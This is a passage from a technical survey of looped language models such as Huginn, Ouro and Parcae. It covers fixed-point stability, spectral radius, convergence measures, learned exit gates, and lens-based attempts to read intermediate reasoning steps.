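$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state after $t$ recurrences, $e$ is the encoded prompt, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains everything nonlinear, including attention. The first term exists because a transformer layer normally adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Without input injection, a pass through the block gives $x_t + \mathcal{R}(x_t)$, so $A$ is the identity matrix and keeps all of the old state.

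In Buehlmaier's one-number version of this equation, each recurrence multiplies the state by $a$ and adds 2. The state settles at $2/(1-a)$, which is 4 for $a = 0.5$ and 20 for $a = 0.9$. At $a = 1$, the state grows by 2 at every recurrence and never settles.

Re-reading the prompt does not by itself bring $A$ below this limit, because if the loop adds $e$ to the state before the layers run, the old state still passes through in full. Huginn and the retrofitted models instead concatenate the two vectors and compress them with a learned matrix. Half of that matrix multiplies the old state in place of the identity, so the loop can shrink part of that state.

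| How the prompt enters each recurrence | Matrix $A$ | Spectral radius of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | Identity | 1 |
| Added to the state | Identity | 1 |
| Joined to the state, then compressed by a learned matrix | Learned, unrestricted | Any value |
| Parcae's method | Learned, diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1 | Below 1 |

The learned matrix $A$ is usually stable at initialisation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues apply the circular law from random matrix theory. If the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spectral radius approaches $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ as the width $D$ of the state grows. With Xavier initialisation, a common method, the spectral radius is about 0.82 for a matrix of the relevant shape.

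Training can push the radius up or leave it low. *Parcae* tracked it in looped models with an unrestricted $A$ and found that it reached 1 or more in the runs where the state exploded and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged. The unrestricted design trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, while Parcae's restricted version trained successfully at all five. Blayney and colleagues measured the radius in finished models and found 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 for a retrofitted OLMo-2. At a radius near 0.5, the copied part of a state eventually fades about as fast as in the first toy example, so if anything lasts longer, the layers must be rebuilding it at each recurrence.

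### Limits of the linear account

Huginn's matrix $A$ has a radius of only 0.24, but its state would stay bounded even if the radius were 2. This is because Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream, the running state to which the layers add their results. Normalising rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so the update no longer has the form $Ax_t + Be + \mathcal{R}$, as Blayney and colleagues point out. How much of the old state survives depends on its size relative to what the layers add. The linear analysis does apply to Parcae and the retrofitted models.

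Even there, the radius of $A$ describes only the part of the update that copies the previous state. Stability near a fixed point depends on the full Jacobian, which is $A$ plus the derivative of $\mathcal{R}$. In one dimension, a loop with $a = 0.24$ is unstable if the layers contribute a slope of 0.9, because each iteration then multiplies small displacements by 1.14. A loop with $a = 1.2$ is stable near its fixed point if the layers contribute a slope of −0.5, which reduces the factor to 0.7.

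Buehlmaier shows, in a small variant of Parcae whose loop retains a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the state, that a radius below 1 keeps the state bounded but does not guarantee that it settles. Each layer normalises its input, so the block can add only a bounded amount $B$ per recurrence, and the state's length cannot stay above $B/(1-\rho)$. By a standard theorem, a fixed point exists within that bound, but the loop may never reach it. When Buehlmaier ran networks with ten sets of random weights, one had not settled after 20,000 iterations at $\rho = 0.3$, and two had not at $\rho = 0.95$. In the networks that did settle, the spectral radius of the full Jacobian averaged 0.84 and 0.99 respectively. The full radius can therefore be much larger than $\rho$, and a loop that retains more of its state settles more slowly.

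### A fixed point for every layer

When a whole block settles, each layer inside it settles too. Take a block of four layers, as in Huginn, and let $x^*$ be its fixed point:

$$B_4(B_3(B_2(B_1(x^*)))) = x^*$$

Call the first layer's output $y = B_1(x^*)$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1(B_4(B_3(B_2(y)))) = y$$

So $y$ is a fixed point of the same loop started at the second layer, and repeating the argument covers the remaining layers. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers. Their proof also holds with input injection, because $e$ is the same at every recurrence.

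The equations allow $x^*$ and $y$ to differ, so a settled state can still cycle from layer to layer. Unlike in the rare orbits, the state at the end of each recurrence stays the same.

Attention has to stabilise along with the states. Within one layer, the attention pattern is

$$S(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X M X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the tokens' states, $M$ combines the layer's learned query and key weights, $d$ is the size of the key vectors, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. The loop reuses $M$, so only $X$ can change the pattern. If the states move by $\Delta = X_t - X_{t-1}$, the scores before scaling change by

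$$X_t M X_t^\top - X_{t-1} M X_{t-1}^\top = \Delta M X_t^\top + X_{t-1} M \Delta^\top$$

Both terms on the right contain $\Delta$. The softmax changes at most half as much as its input, which gives the bound

$$\lVert S(X_t) - S(X_{t-1}) \rVert \le \frac{b\,\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $b$ is the maximum size of $X$ and $\kappa$ is the size of $M$. As the steps shrink to zero, so must the changes in attention. An ordinary transformer has no such constraint, because each of its layers has a different $M$.

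Measurements in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* fit this picture. The relative change in Huginn's attention keys had already fallen to 0.044 halfway through the 32 recurrences. But stable attention is only weak evidence of a settled state. Ouro's attention patterns also stay very similar from one pass to the next over eight loops, although its states never reach a fixed point.

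### Changing the architecture before any training

To separate the effects of architecture from those of learning, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights. They copied the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, tried each with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five sets of weights.

No model without injection settled. With injection, most of the normalisation schemes led to a stable fixed point, so a loop can settle before any training. Ouro's scheme was the exception and remained unstable. In the models that normalise only the input to each layer, injection moved the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian inside the unit circle, which confirmed the effect.

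One configuration without injection looked stable by cosine similarity, which compares only directions, but its states had not converged. They kept growing until each layer's contribution was too small by comparison to change their direction much.

Labovich's theory suggests that settling would be of little use in a carry loop. A fixed point of such a loop solves $x = f(x)$, which has as many equations as unknowns, so for almost all weights the solutions are isolated points. Because the prompt does not appear in the equation, it can determine which fixed point the state reaches, but it cannot shift that point slightly to represent a slightly different answer. In a re-read loop, the equation is $x = f(x, e)$, which includes the prompt through $e$, so the solution can move continuously with the prompt.

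### Setting the spectral radius by hand

Random weights only show how a model behaves before training, so Blayney and colleagues also trained several versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae. In some, they replaced the learned matrix $A$ with a single number $\rho$, which fixes the spectral radius of the copied part, and set it to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. Another version kept the learned matrix. They trained the models at random depths with a mean of 8 recurrences and a cap of 16, then tested them at up to 128.

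At $\rho = 1.0$ the states kept growing, as in the one-number example, and perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose at depths beyond those used in training. In the stable versions, state size and perplexity both stayed steady. Blayney and colleagues also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. At $\rho = 0.25$, this profile stayed close to its recurrence-16 form from recurrence 17 to 128, while at $\rho = 1.0$ it drifted away.

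This is the best causal evidence in the section, because the models differ in only one number. It shows that fully retaining the old state can destabilise a loop that has input injection and random training depths. The models are small and do not normalise the residual stream, so the result transfers more readily to the retrofitted models than to Huginn.

### Ouro's drift

Several features of Ouro work against settling. It has no input injection, its normalisation scheme was unstable in the untrained models, and it was trained with at most four loops. Zhu and colleagues report that the base models perform best at around four loops and worse with more. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro far past that depth, its layers lost the consistent attention profiles they had shown within the trained range.

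*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) injected noise into Ouro's states and ran the model for six loops, two more than it was trained with. With small amounts of noise, the steps between states became shorter over the first four loops but not over the last two. This suggests that training taught the model to make smaller and smaller corrections over the loops covered by the loss, but did not teach it to keep the state stable afterwards.

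The lack of injection therefore only partly explains Ouro's drift. Adding injection alone might not make Ouro settle, given how its normalisation behaved in the untrained models.

### Pushing Huginn off course

The linear theory does not cover Huginn, so researchers have to test the model's stability directly. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) added random noise with a tenth of the state's length partway through the loop and tracked the resulting difference in the state. In Huginn, each recurrence shrank the difference to 0.892 times its previous size. At that rate, it would take 35 recurrences to fall below 2% of its initial size. The model's own steps shrank at a similar rate, about 12% per recurrence, going from 92% of the state's length to 1.9% over 32 recurrences.

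Dau and colleagues found that noise grew in every other model they tested, including two ordinary transformers and a 543-million-parameter looped model called Sona. They also trained Sona for 1,000 more steps with random depths. Its growth factor ended at 1.053, compared with 1.069 after the same amount of training at a fixed depth, so brief random-depth training late in the process did not make Sona stable. They leave the cause of Huginn's stability open, but the tests on untrained networks make its architecture a likely candidate.

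The description of Huginn as a contraction mapping goes beyond the evidence. Random noise in 5,280 dimensions has only a small component along any one direction, so an average over such noise could easily miss a few directions along which perturbations orbit or grow. Such directions would allow for the rare orbits.

Kolawole and colleagues ran a harsher test by rounding the looped block's weights to three bits. With these weights, a loop that settles should end up in a slightly wrong state, and running the original weights should bring it back. Rounding cut Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K from 42% to 3%, but accuracy returned to 40% when the second half of the 32 recurrences used the original weights. The retrofitted OLMo-2 fell from 41% to 2% and recovered to 45%. Each score comes from 100 questions and is uncertain by about 10 points, but the recoveries are far larger than that. The states must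 therefore have returned from points far enough away to make most of the answers wrong.

Ouro's smaller version stayed at 0%, while its larger version recovered from 0% to 50%, against 81% with the original weights. With a milder form of compression, the smaller version recovered from 7% to 66%. Ouro had only two loops in which to recover, so the comparison with Huginn is uneven.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, reached the opposite conclusion about Huginn. They classified none of 2,585 token trajectories, from seven kinds of task, as settling. They estimate that small displacements neither grow nor shrink on average, but concede that normalisation partly forces this result by fixing the length of the state. They base their conclusion on the steps, which they report do not get shorter even after the predicted answer has stopped changing.

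This conflicts with the step lengths that Dau and colleagues measured, the distances that Blayney and colleagues plotted, and the shrinking changes in the attention keys. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. The balance of evidence favours settling, because several groups using different methods found that Huginn settles, and the recovery after compression would be hard to explain if its states kept moving at full speed.

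### What a settled state implies

Viakhirev and colleagues prove that once a state has settled enough, further iterations cannot change its prediction. Let $R_t$ be the total length of the steps the state has yet to take, and let $\mu$ be its distance to the nearest state that would produce a different prediction. The state can never end up further than $R_t$ from where it is now, so if $R_t < \mu$, the prediction cannot change. In Huginn, the last step is 1.9% of the state's length. If later steps keep shrinking by 12% per recurrence, they add up to at most about 14% of that length. Whether that is small enough depends on the token's $\mu$.

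The guarantee applies equally to wrong predictions. When Kolawole and colleagues compressed a deep equilibrium model until its predictions failed, its solver met the convergence test 481 times more closely than with the original weights, but at the wrong fixed point. In Viakhirev and colleagues' experiments, a small Sudoku model without connections along rows, columns and boxes settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles. The block that learned to ignore its state during Huginn's development is a similar case.

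A correct answer can also disappear as the state settles. Buehlmaier trained a small looped model to copy a symbol across a gap, restricting attention so that the symbol could move only one position per iteration, which forced the model to work in sequential steps. Training always used eight iterations. On the widest gap, accuracy was 100% after eight iterations, 89% after nine and 42% after ten, and from twelve on it was no better than chance. Training had also made the fixed point more stable, lowering the Jacobian radius from 0.84 to 0.72. The useful computation happened before the state reached the fixed point. Varying the depth during training, as Huginn's developers did, kept the answer readable over the range of depths used, but not far outside it.

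Both a serial chain of thought and refinement can end in a state that stops changing, so settling does not distinguish between them. Settling does limit the time available for a chain of thought, which has to finish its steps before the state stops changing. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this kind of stability helps or restricts reasoning. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also lists as unsolved whether looped models have periodic orbits that carry out computation.

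## Measurements of how many iterations each token needs

The number of iterations a token needs depends on what one measures. Researchers have recorded when the state stops moving, when the output probabilities stop changing, and when the most likely next token changes for the last time. These events can happen at very different iterations for the same token, and the prediction can become final long before the state settles. Whether a model needs more iterations for some tokens than for others may therefore depend on the measure used.

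### Three clocks

The state clock uses $\rho_i$, the relative change in a token's latent state at recurrence $i$ (the length of the step divided by the length of the previous state). A token's convergence depth is the first recurrence from which this change stays below a threshold $\tau$ until the end of the run:

$$d_{\text{state}} = \min\{i : \rho_j < \tau \text{ for all } j \ge i\}$$

The distribution clock compares the probabilities $p_i$ that the coda produces after successive recurrences. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

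$$d_{\text{dist}} = \min\Big\{i : \sum_v p_i(v) \log \frac{p_i(v)}{p_{i-1}(v)} < \epsilon\Big\}$$

The top-token clock uses only the most likely token $a_i$ after each recurrence, and finds when it becomes the same as the final one for good:

$$d_{\text{top}} = \min\{i : a_j = a_r \text{ for all } j \ge i\}$$

A model can use the distribution-based definition to decide when to stop while it is running. The other two definitions require the complete run, because a hidden state that has settled might start moving again, and the model might return to a token it had stopped predicting.

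Different measurements can give different iteration counts for the same token. For example, suppose a model chooses between the tokens 7 and 12, and its state contains just two numbers. The coda reads only the first number, which is token 7's score minus token 12's score. After $i$ recurrences the state is $(4 - 10 \cdot 0.5^i,\; 10 \cdot 0.8^i)$, and a score difference of $g$ gives token 7 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

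| Recurrence | State | Top token | Probability of 7 | KL divergence from the previous step | Relative change in state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.00, 8.00) | 12 | 27% | 1.03 | 46% |
| 2 | (1.50, 6.40) | 7 | 82% | 0.66 | 37% |
| 5 | (3.69, 3.28) | 7 | 97.6% | 0.0013 | 17% |
| 6 | (3.84, 2.62) | 7 | 97.9% | 0.0003 | 14% |
| 15 | (4.00, 0.35) | 7 | 98.2% | below 0.0001 | 2.2% |
| 16 | (4.00, 0.28) | 7 | 98.2% | below 0.0001 | 1.8% |

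The top token is final after 2 recurrences. The distribution clock, with a threshold of 0.0005, stops at 6, and the state clock, with a threshold of 2%, stops at 16. The last ten recurrences only shrink the number that the state clock measures, which the coda does not use as input. The state clock can also stop before the top token is final, because a tiny change in the state can swap two tokens that are almost tied.

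### The order in which tokens settle

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured convergence depth in Huginn with the 2% threshold. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, even though attention makes each token's state depend on the tokens before it. The rank correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14, where 1 would mean that later tokens always needed more iterations.

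A later token's hidden state can settle before an earlier token's if the later token attends little to the earlier one. Position therefore accounts for little of the variation in how many iterations tokens need. The first Huginn plots, in which the tokens in "really wronged" converged slowly, suggest that content matters more, but they covered only a few conversations.

### Stopping when the distribution stops changing

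Huginn's developers used the KL divergence between two successive predictions as an exit rule. When it falls below 0.0005, the loop stops and the model moves on to the next token. They call this a zero-shot ability because they had not trained Huginn to exit early. If a token exits after ten recurrences, it has no keys and values for the eleventh. A later token that reaches the eleventh recurrence attends to the most recent ones available instead, which works because the same weights produce the keys and values at every recurrence.

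Using the early-exit rule, Huginn answered the first 50 questions from various categories of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, posed as free-form chat. It took on average 3.5 more recurrences per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, it scored 5.56 out of 10 with early exits and 5.63 without. The standard error of these scores is about 0.39, so the test rules out a collapse in quality but not a moderate loss.

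The extra time on moral scenarios need not mean extra deliberation. With two possible tokens, a small change $\Delta g$ in the lead produces a KL divergence of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\,(\Delta g)^2$$

This is 13 times larger at $p = 50\%$ than at $p = 98\%$, so a token with several plausible continuations takes longer to pass the exit test than a predictable one, even if the scores change by equal amounts. If those changes shrink by 12% per recurrence, as Huginn's steps do on average, a factor of 13 adds about ten recurrences. Prose about a moral question probably allows more choices of wording than a worked calculation, and that alone could produce a difference of 3.5 recurrences.

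Huginn's developers also tried warm starts, in which the loop begins from the previous token's last state rather than from fresh noise. This saved one or two recurrences per token on average, and on some subjects, such as philosophy, more tokens exited early. The saving could mean that the model continues a chain of reasoning from one token to the next, but simply starting closer to the final state would have the same effect. If the distance to that state shrinks by about 11% per recurrence, as in the noise tests of Dau and colleagues, starting 10 to 20% closer would save one or two recurrences.

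### Eight looped models compared

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* applied the state and top-token clocks to eight models. The researchers used up to 300 prompts from each of several sets, including GSM8K, competition problems from the MATH benchmark, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Each model wrote its answer at full depth, always choosing the most likely token. The researchers then recorded every token's state and prediction after each iteration.

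A state counted as settled if its steps near the end of the loop were on average less than a quarter as long as those near the start. Huginn ran for 16 iterations, half its average in training. The "Thinking" models are versions of Ouro trained further in written reasoning, and LoopUS is converted from the ordinary transformer Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Iterations run | Layers passed by the end of iteration 1 | Tokens whose state settled | Answer tokens final at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% were final |
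|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 24 | 10–19% | 80% | 2–5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 24 | 40–62% | 76% | 2–4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 48 | 93–96% | 89% | 1–2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 48 | 86–92% | 85% | 2–3 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 28 | 100% | 33% | 2 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 24 | 100% | 88% | 2–3 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 14 | 100% | 88% | 1–2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 8 | 98–99% | 33% | 8–11 |

In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first iteration. In LoopUS, 33% were final after the first iteration and 96% after the second. Only Huginn changed its predictions gradually. Its top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, compared with less than once in every other model. Ranges show the variation between prompt sets.

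The amount of computation in one iteration varies widely between models. After one iteration, a token has passed through eight layers in Huginn, counting the prelude and coda, and 48 in the larger Ouro. Huginn reaches 36 to 48 layers at iterations 8 to 11, which is also when 90% of its tokens have become final. Its tokens may therefore need many iterations partly because each one does so little computation. This cannot be the full explanation, because 88% of tokens in the retrofitted OLMo-2 were final after 14 layers, although those layers came from a model that had already learned to predict text without looping.

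The settling test is also easier to pass with more iterations. If each step is 20% shorter than the last, the late steps are 41% as long as the early ones over Ouro's six iterations, which fails the test, and 11% as long over Huginn's 16, which passes. Parcae settled on every token in only eight iterations, so loop length does not explain the smaller Ouro's low score. Most tokens in the larger Ouro passed the test, but like other tests of step length, it cannot establish that they reached a fixed point.

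In every model, the top token stopped changing before the state settled. The researchers also added up the KL divergence between successive predictions and calculated the share that came after the top token was final. This share was 73 to 88% in Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2, 46% in Huginn and 35% in LoopUS. In most of these models, then, the later iterations adjust the probabilities without changing the top token.

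This pattern fits refinement better than a long latent chain of thought, but the averages combine routine words with the few tokens a calculation depends on, such as the digits of a result, so they could hide longer computation on those few tokens. A model that writes out its solution can also spread a long calculation over many tokens, so that each one needs little computation. Of the eight models, Huginn has the most room for a sequence of steps that would be visible in the top token.

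### Why scores keep moving while the answer stays

A large change in the scores can leave the top answer in place. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain this with the gaps between competing answers. Let $g_b$ be the lead of the current favourite over answer $b$, and let $u_b$ be the amount by which $b$ gains on the favourite during the rest of the loop. The favourite wins at the end exactly when

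$$u_b < g_b \quad \text{for every competitor } b$$

Suppose that the scores for the four answers to a multiple-choice question, which are logarithms of probabilities, change as follows:

| Answer | Score now | Final score | Change | Behind A now | Gain on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | – | – |
| B | −3.6 | −2.8 | +0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C | −5.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
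| D | −6.0 | −5.5 | +0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The largest change is 2.0. Judged by that number alone, A's lead of 0.6 looks very insecure, because in the worst case a competitor rises by 2.0 and A falls by 2.0, which would close a gap of 4.0.

The worst case is too pessimistic for three reasons. First, all four scores rose, and a shared rise does not affect the ranking. Here it means that the total probability of the four answers grew from 9% to 25%. Second, the largest change in the gap between any two answers was 1.5, between C and D, and neither is the favourite, A. The largest gain on A was only 1.0. Third, C made that gain but started 2.0 behind A, while the close rival B lost ground. As a result, A's lead grew to 0.8.

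Luo and Yu measured how much each reason for an answer's survival matters in Huginn, using the answer-letter scores on 128 MMLU questions. They checked recurrences 8, 16 and 24 for the earliest point at which the leading answer provably could not be overtaken, and recorded 32 if there was none. The worst-case test gave an average of 21.7 recurrences. Removing movement shared by all the scores reduced this to 18.5, counting only rivals' gains on the leading answer reduced it to 15.6, and comparing each rival's gain with that rival's own gap reduced it to 12.2. All these tests need the final scores, so they can't be used to decide when to stop a running model.

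They also compared the real score changes with shuffled ones, which assigned the same four numbers to the four answers in every possible order. The shuffled changes would have kept Huginn's current top-scoring answer in 82% of cases on MMLU and 77% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The real changes kept it in 78% and 70%. Huginn's later recurrences therefore change the top answer somewhat more often than randomly assigned changes of the same size would, which counts against the idea that later recurrences merely reinforce an early guess. In Ouro the difference was too small to interpret.

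### Accuracy along the loop

A final answer may still be wrong, so *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* measured accuracy at each iteration by having the models predict the tokens of the prompts, where the correct next token is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62%, with 95% of the gain achieved by iterations 8 to 10, and did not fall afterwards. Looping corrected Huginn's predictions for 19% of all tokens and made correct predictions wrong for 2.5%. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 gained only 2 to 4 percentage points before levelling off.

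The base Ouro models were most accurate at iteration 3 or 4, close to their training depth. The smaller one rose from 53% to about 60%, then fell to 58% by iteration 6. Both Thinking models were less accurate at the last iteration than at the first, and looping made more correct predictions wrong than wrong predictions correct. This does not show that looping harms their reasoning, because predicting the words of a user's question is a different task from solving it, and their additional training was for written reasoning.

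For 3 to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the right token but the last one did not. A majority vote across iterations never beat the best single iteration, so these correct predictions are hard to use without knowing which iteration to pick.

Luo and Yu tracked Huginn's answers to 128 whole MMLU questions and found that 61 changed between recurrences 4 and 32. Huginn corrected 24 answers, changed 7 from right to wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 30 cases. After recurrence 16, it corrected 4 answers and changed 6 from right to wrong. The last recurrence still changed 4 answers, so the top token sometimes changes after the state has almost stopped moving.

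How often Huginn appears to change its answer between iterations depends greatly on how the answer is read. When choosing between answer letters, Huginn was right on only 34% of the MMLU questions and 21% of the ARC-Challenge questions, where guessing would give about 25%, so many of its changes may be from one guess to another. On a smaller set of 32 questions from each benchmark, Luo and Yu also scored the full text of each answer, with no list of options in the prompt. The share of intermediate answers that differed from the final one fell from 34% to 6% on ARC-Challenge and from 36% to 7% on MMLU.

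### Learned exit gates

Exit gates like Ouro's let a model learn when to stop. After each loop $t$, the gate computes a probability $e_t$ of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop $t$ is then

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j)$$

with whatever remains assigned to the last loop. In use, the model stops once the sum $q_1 + \dots + q_t$ reaches a chosen threshold.

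*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that these gates fire well after the top token is final. Ouro's top tokens became final after 1.4 to 1.8 iterations on average, and its gates fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations later. In LoopUS the delay was 16.6 iterations. The researchers counted a gate as firing only when $e_t$ rose above 50% and stayed there, which is stricter than the usual rule. If $e_t$ is 30% at every iteration, it never passes 50%, but the cumulative exit probability, which the usual rule uses, reaches 51% at the second iteration. The last stage of training also taught Ouro's gate to continue while the prediction error was still falling, and the error can keep falling long after the top token is final. In the two-token example, the error $-\log p$ for the token 7 falls from 0.20 at iteration 2 to 0.02 at iteration 6.

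Training a gate together with the model can damage the hidden states. Because the probabilities $q_t$ also weight the training loss, as in Ouro, the gate affects what every loop learns. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated loss weighting from the choice of when to exit. They trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, in expressions with up to ten operations. Some models had a gate, while others had no gate and used fixed loss weights for each loop. For the models without a gate, a simple rule chose the exit afterwards, such as exiting when the top answer's score was far enough ahead of the next one.

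With the best fixed weights, the simple rule reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.4 loops and 99% after 1.6. In the gated models, training pulled the stopping probabilities towards a set of target weights. When the targets were those same fixed weights, models with a linear gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, those with a more complex gate needed 3.6, and neither kind reached 98%. When the target weights were equal for every loop, models with a linear gate reached 98%, but needed 4.5 loops. Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to their states. The new gates worked well on the models trained with fixed weights but did not improve those trained with a gate, so the problem lay mainly in the states that joint training had produced.

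These experiments also compared three exit rules in one model. A rule based on confidence stopped after 1.26 loops on average, one based on KL divergence after 2.32, and one that waited for the state to stop moving much after 5.80, all with at least 99.5% accuracy. The last rule made the model slower than running all six loops without any exit rule.

The advantage of simple rules did not clearly carry over to Ouro. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with the best of several simple rules on six benchmarks at two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most accuracy differences were small and came from single runs, so the results are roughly even.

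### Whether harder problems take more iterations

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found little evidence that tokens need more iterations in harder problems. It used the MATH dataset, whose problems are graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). Between levels 1 and 5, the number of top-token changes per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than 3 percentage points. The behavior of Ouro's exit gates also hardly varied with the level.

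The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the number of top-token changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the operands grew from one digit to three. The answers to these questions contain little besides the calculation, so an effect of difficulty would be easier to detect than in a long solution full of routine words. But more changes do not necessarily mean more steps of calculation, because a model also switches between candidates more often when its predictions are less certain.

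The flat results on MATH have a similar limit. A hard problem may require a longer solution without more iterations on the average token, and an average over all tokens would miss extra iterations at a few crucial tokens. The MATH results do rule out a general increase in iterations per token across the whole answer. The Huginn exit results don't support such an increase either, since high-school mathematics took fewer recurrences per token than moral scenarios.

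Difficulty had a clearer effect in the small arithmetic models that Popescu and colleagues trained with fixed weights. Predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when expressions had more operations, including expressions longer than any in training. With equal weight on every loop, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the uncertainty of the prediction, averaged over loops, was 1.00. The correlation between the number of operations and the movement of the state was only 0.35 and varied widely between training runs. In these models, slow convergence of the state is therefore weak evidence that a token is hard.

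## Attempts to read reasoning steps from the intermediate states

To find out whether Huginn computes 6 before 7 when it calculates 2 × 3 + 1, researchers have to translate the states inside the loop into something readable, because the time a token takes to settle does not show what the model computed. Some use lenses, which apply the model's own prediction layers to those states. Others train probes, small classifiers that recover a chosen piece of information from recorded states.

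### The logit lens and the coda lens

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied two lenses to Huginn. They treated the loop as one long stack of layers, 68 of them at 16 recurrences, and translated the state $h$ after every layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for ordinary transformers, sends the state straight to the prediction head:

$$z = \text{RMSNorm}(h)\, W_U$$

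RMSNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the matrix $W_U$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score in $z$ is the dot product of the rescaled state with that token's column. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers, here written $C$ without the prediction head:

$$z = \text{RMSNorm}\big(C(\text{RMSNorm}(h))\big)\, W_U$$

Neither lens needs training. After the last of the four recurrent layers, the coda lens gives the prediction Huginn would make if the loop stopped there. After the other three layers, the lens feeds the coda a kind of state it never received in training.

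The questions came from a set of 2,000 used to test GPT-3. Each combines three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) * 2. To suppress written reasoning, the prompt included a system message and four worked examples directing Huginn to return only the final answer. Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

### Digits after one layer, unrelated words after the next

The two lenses gave contradictory pictures of the same states. These are the five highest-scoring tokens for one question at the sixteenth recurrence:

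| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First recurrent layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern across the first 100 questions. With the logit lens, a large share of the top five tokens after Huginn's first three layers were digits or minus signs, but almost none were after the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all were after the fourth layer and almost none were after the first two. A researcher who used only the logit lens would therefore miss the numeric tokens that the coda lens finds after the fourth layer.

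The coda's success after the fourth layer is expected because it was trained on that layer's output. Lu and colleagues suggest that the logit lens fails there because the state feeds both the coda and the next recurrence, which may force it into an unusual format.

In ordinary transformers, the logit lens typically shows a rough guess in the early layers that improves smoothly. Lu and colleagues argue that the same pattern in Huginn would have been strong evidence against a latent chain of thought. They found large jumps instead, but this doesn't show that Huginn has a latent chain of thought. The jumps recur at the same layer in every pass, so they probably reflect how each layer encodes information, not the stage a calculation has reached. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar cycle in Ouro. In Ouro's later loops, the early layers turn the state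 away from the format of a next-token prediction and the late layers turn it back, so the logit lens becomes less accurate and then recovers within each loop.

Comparing the same layer across recurrences removes this cycle. After the first recurrence, the coda lens returned the same five tokens, including a minus sign and "Answer", for three different questions. By the eighth, it returned digits that differed between questions. In a five-week student project, von Busch reproduced the dependence on the layer and found decoded answers that changed from wrong to right over the recurrences. This preliminary, qualitative observation fits refinement at least as well as a chain of steps, because the earlier wrong answer need not be an intermediate result.

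### Looking for the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1

To look for a chain of steps, Lu and colleagues tracked two tokens, the intermediate result and the final answer. In 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. They kept only the 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose two results were different single digits. At every recurrence, they recorded each token's rank in the full vocabulary, with the highest-scoring token ranked first. They used the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth, where the lenses had given the most sensible output.

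If Huginn calculated in steps, 6 should have risen in rank first and 7 some recurrences later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few recurrences under both lenses. The curves for the other layers showed no delay between 6 and 7 either.

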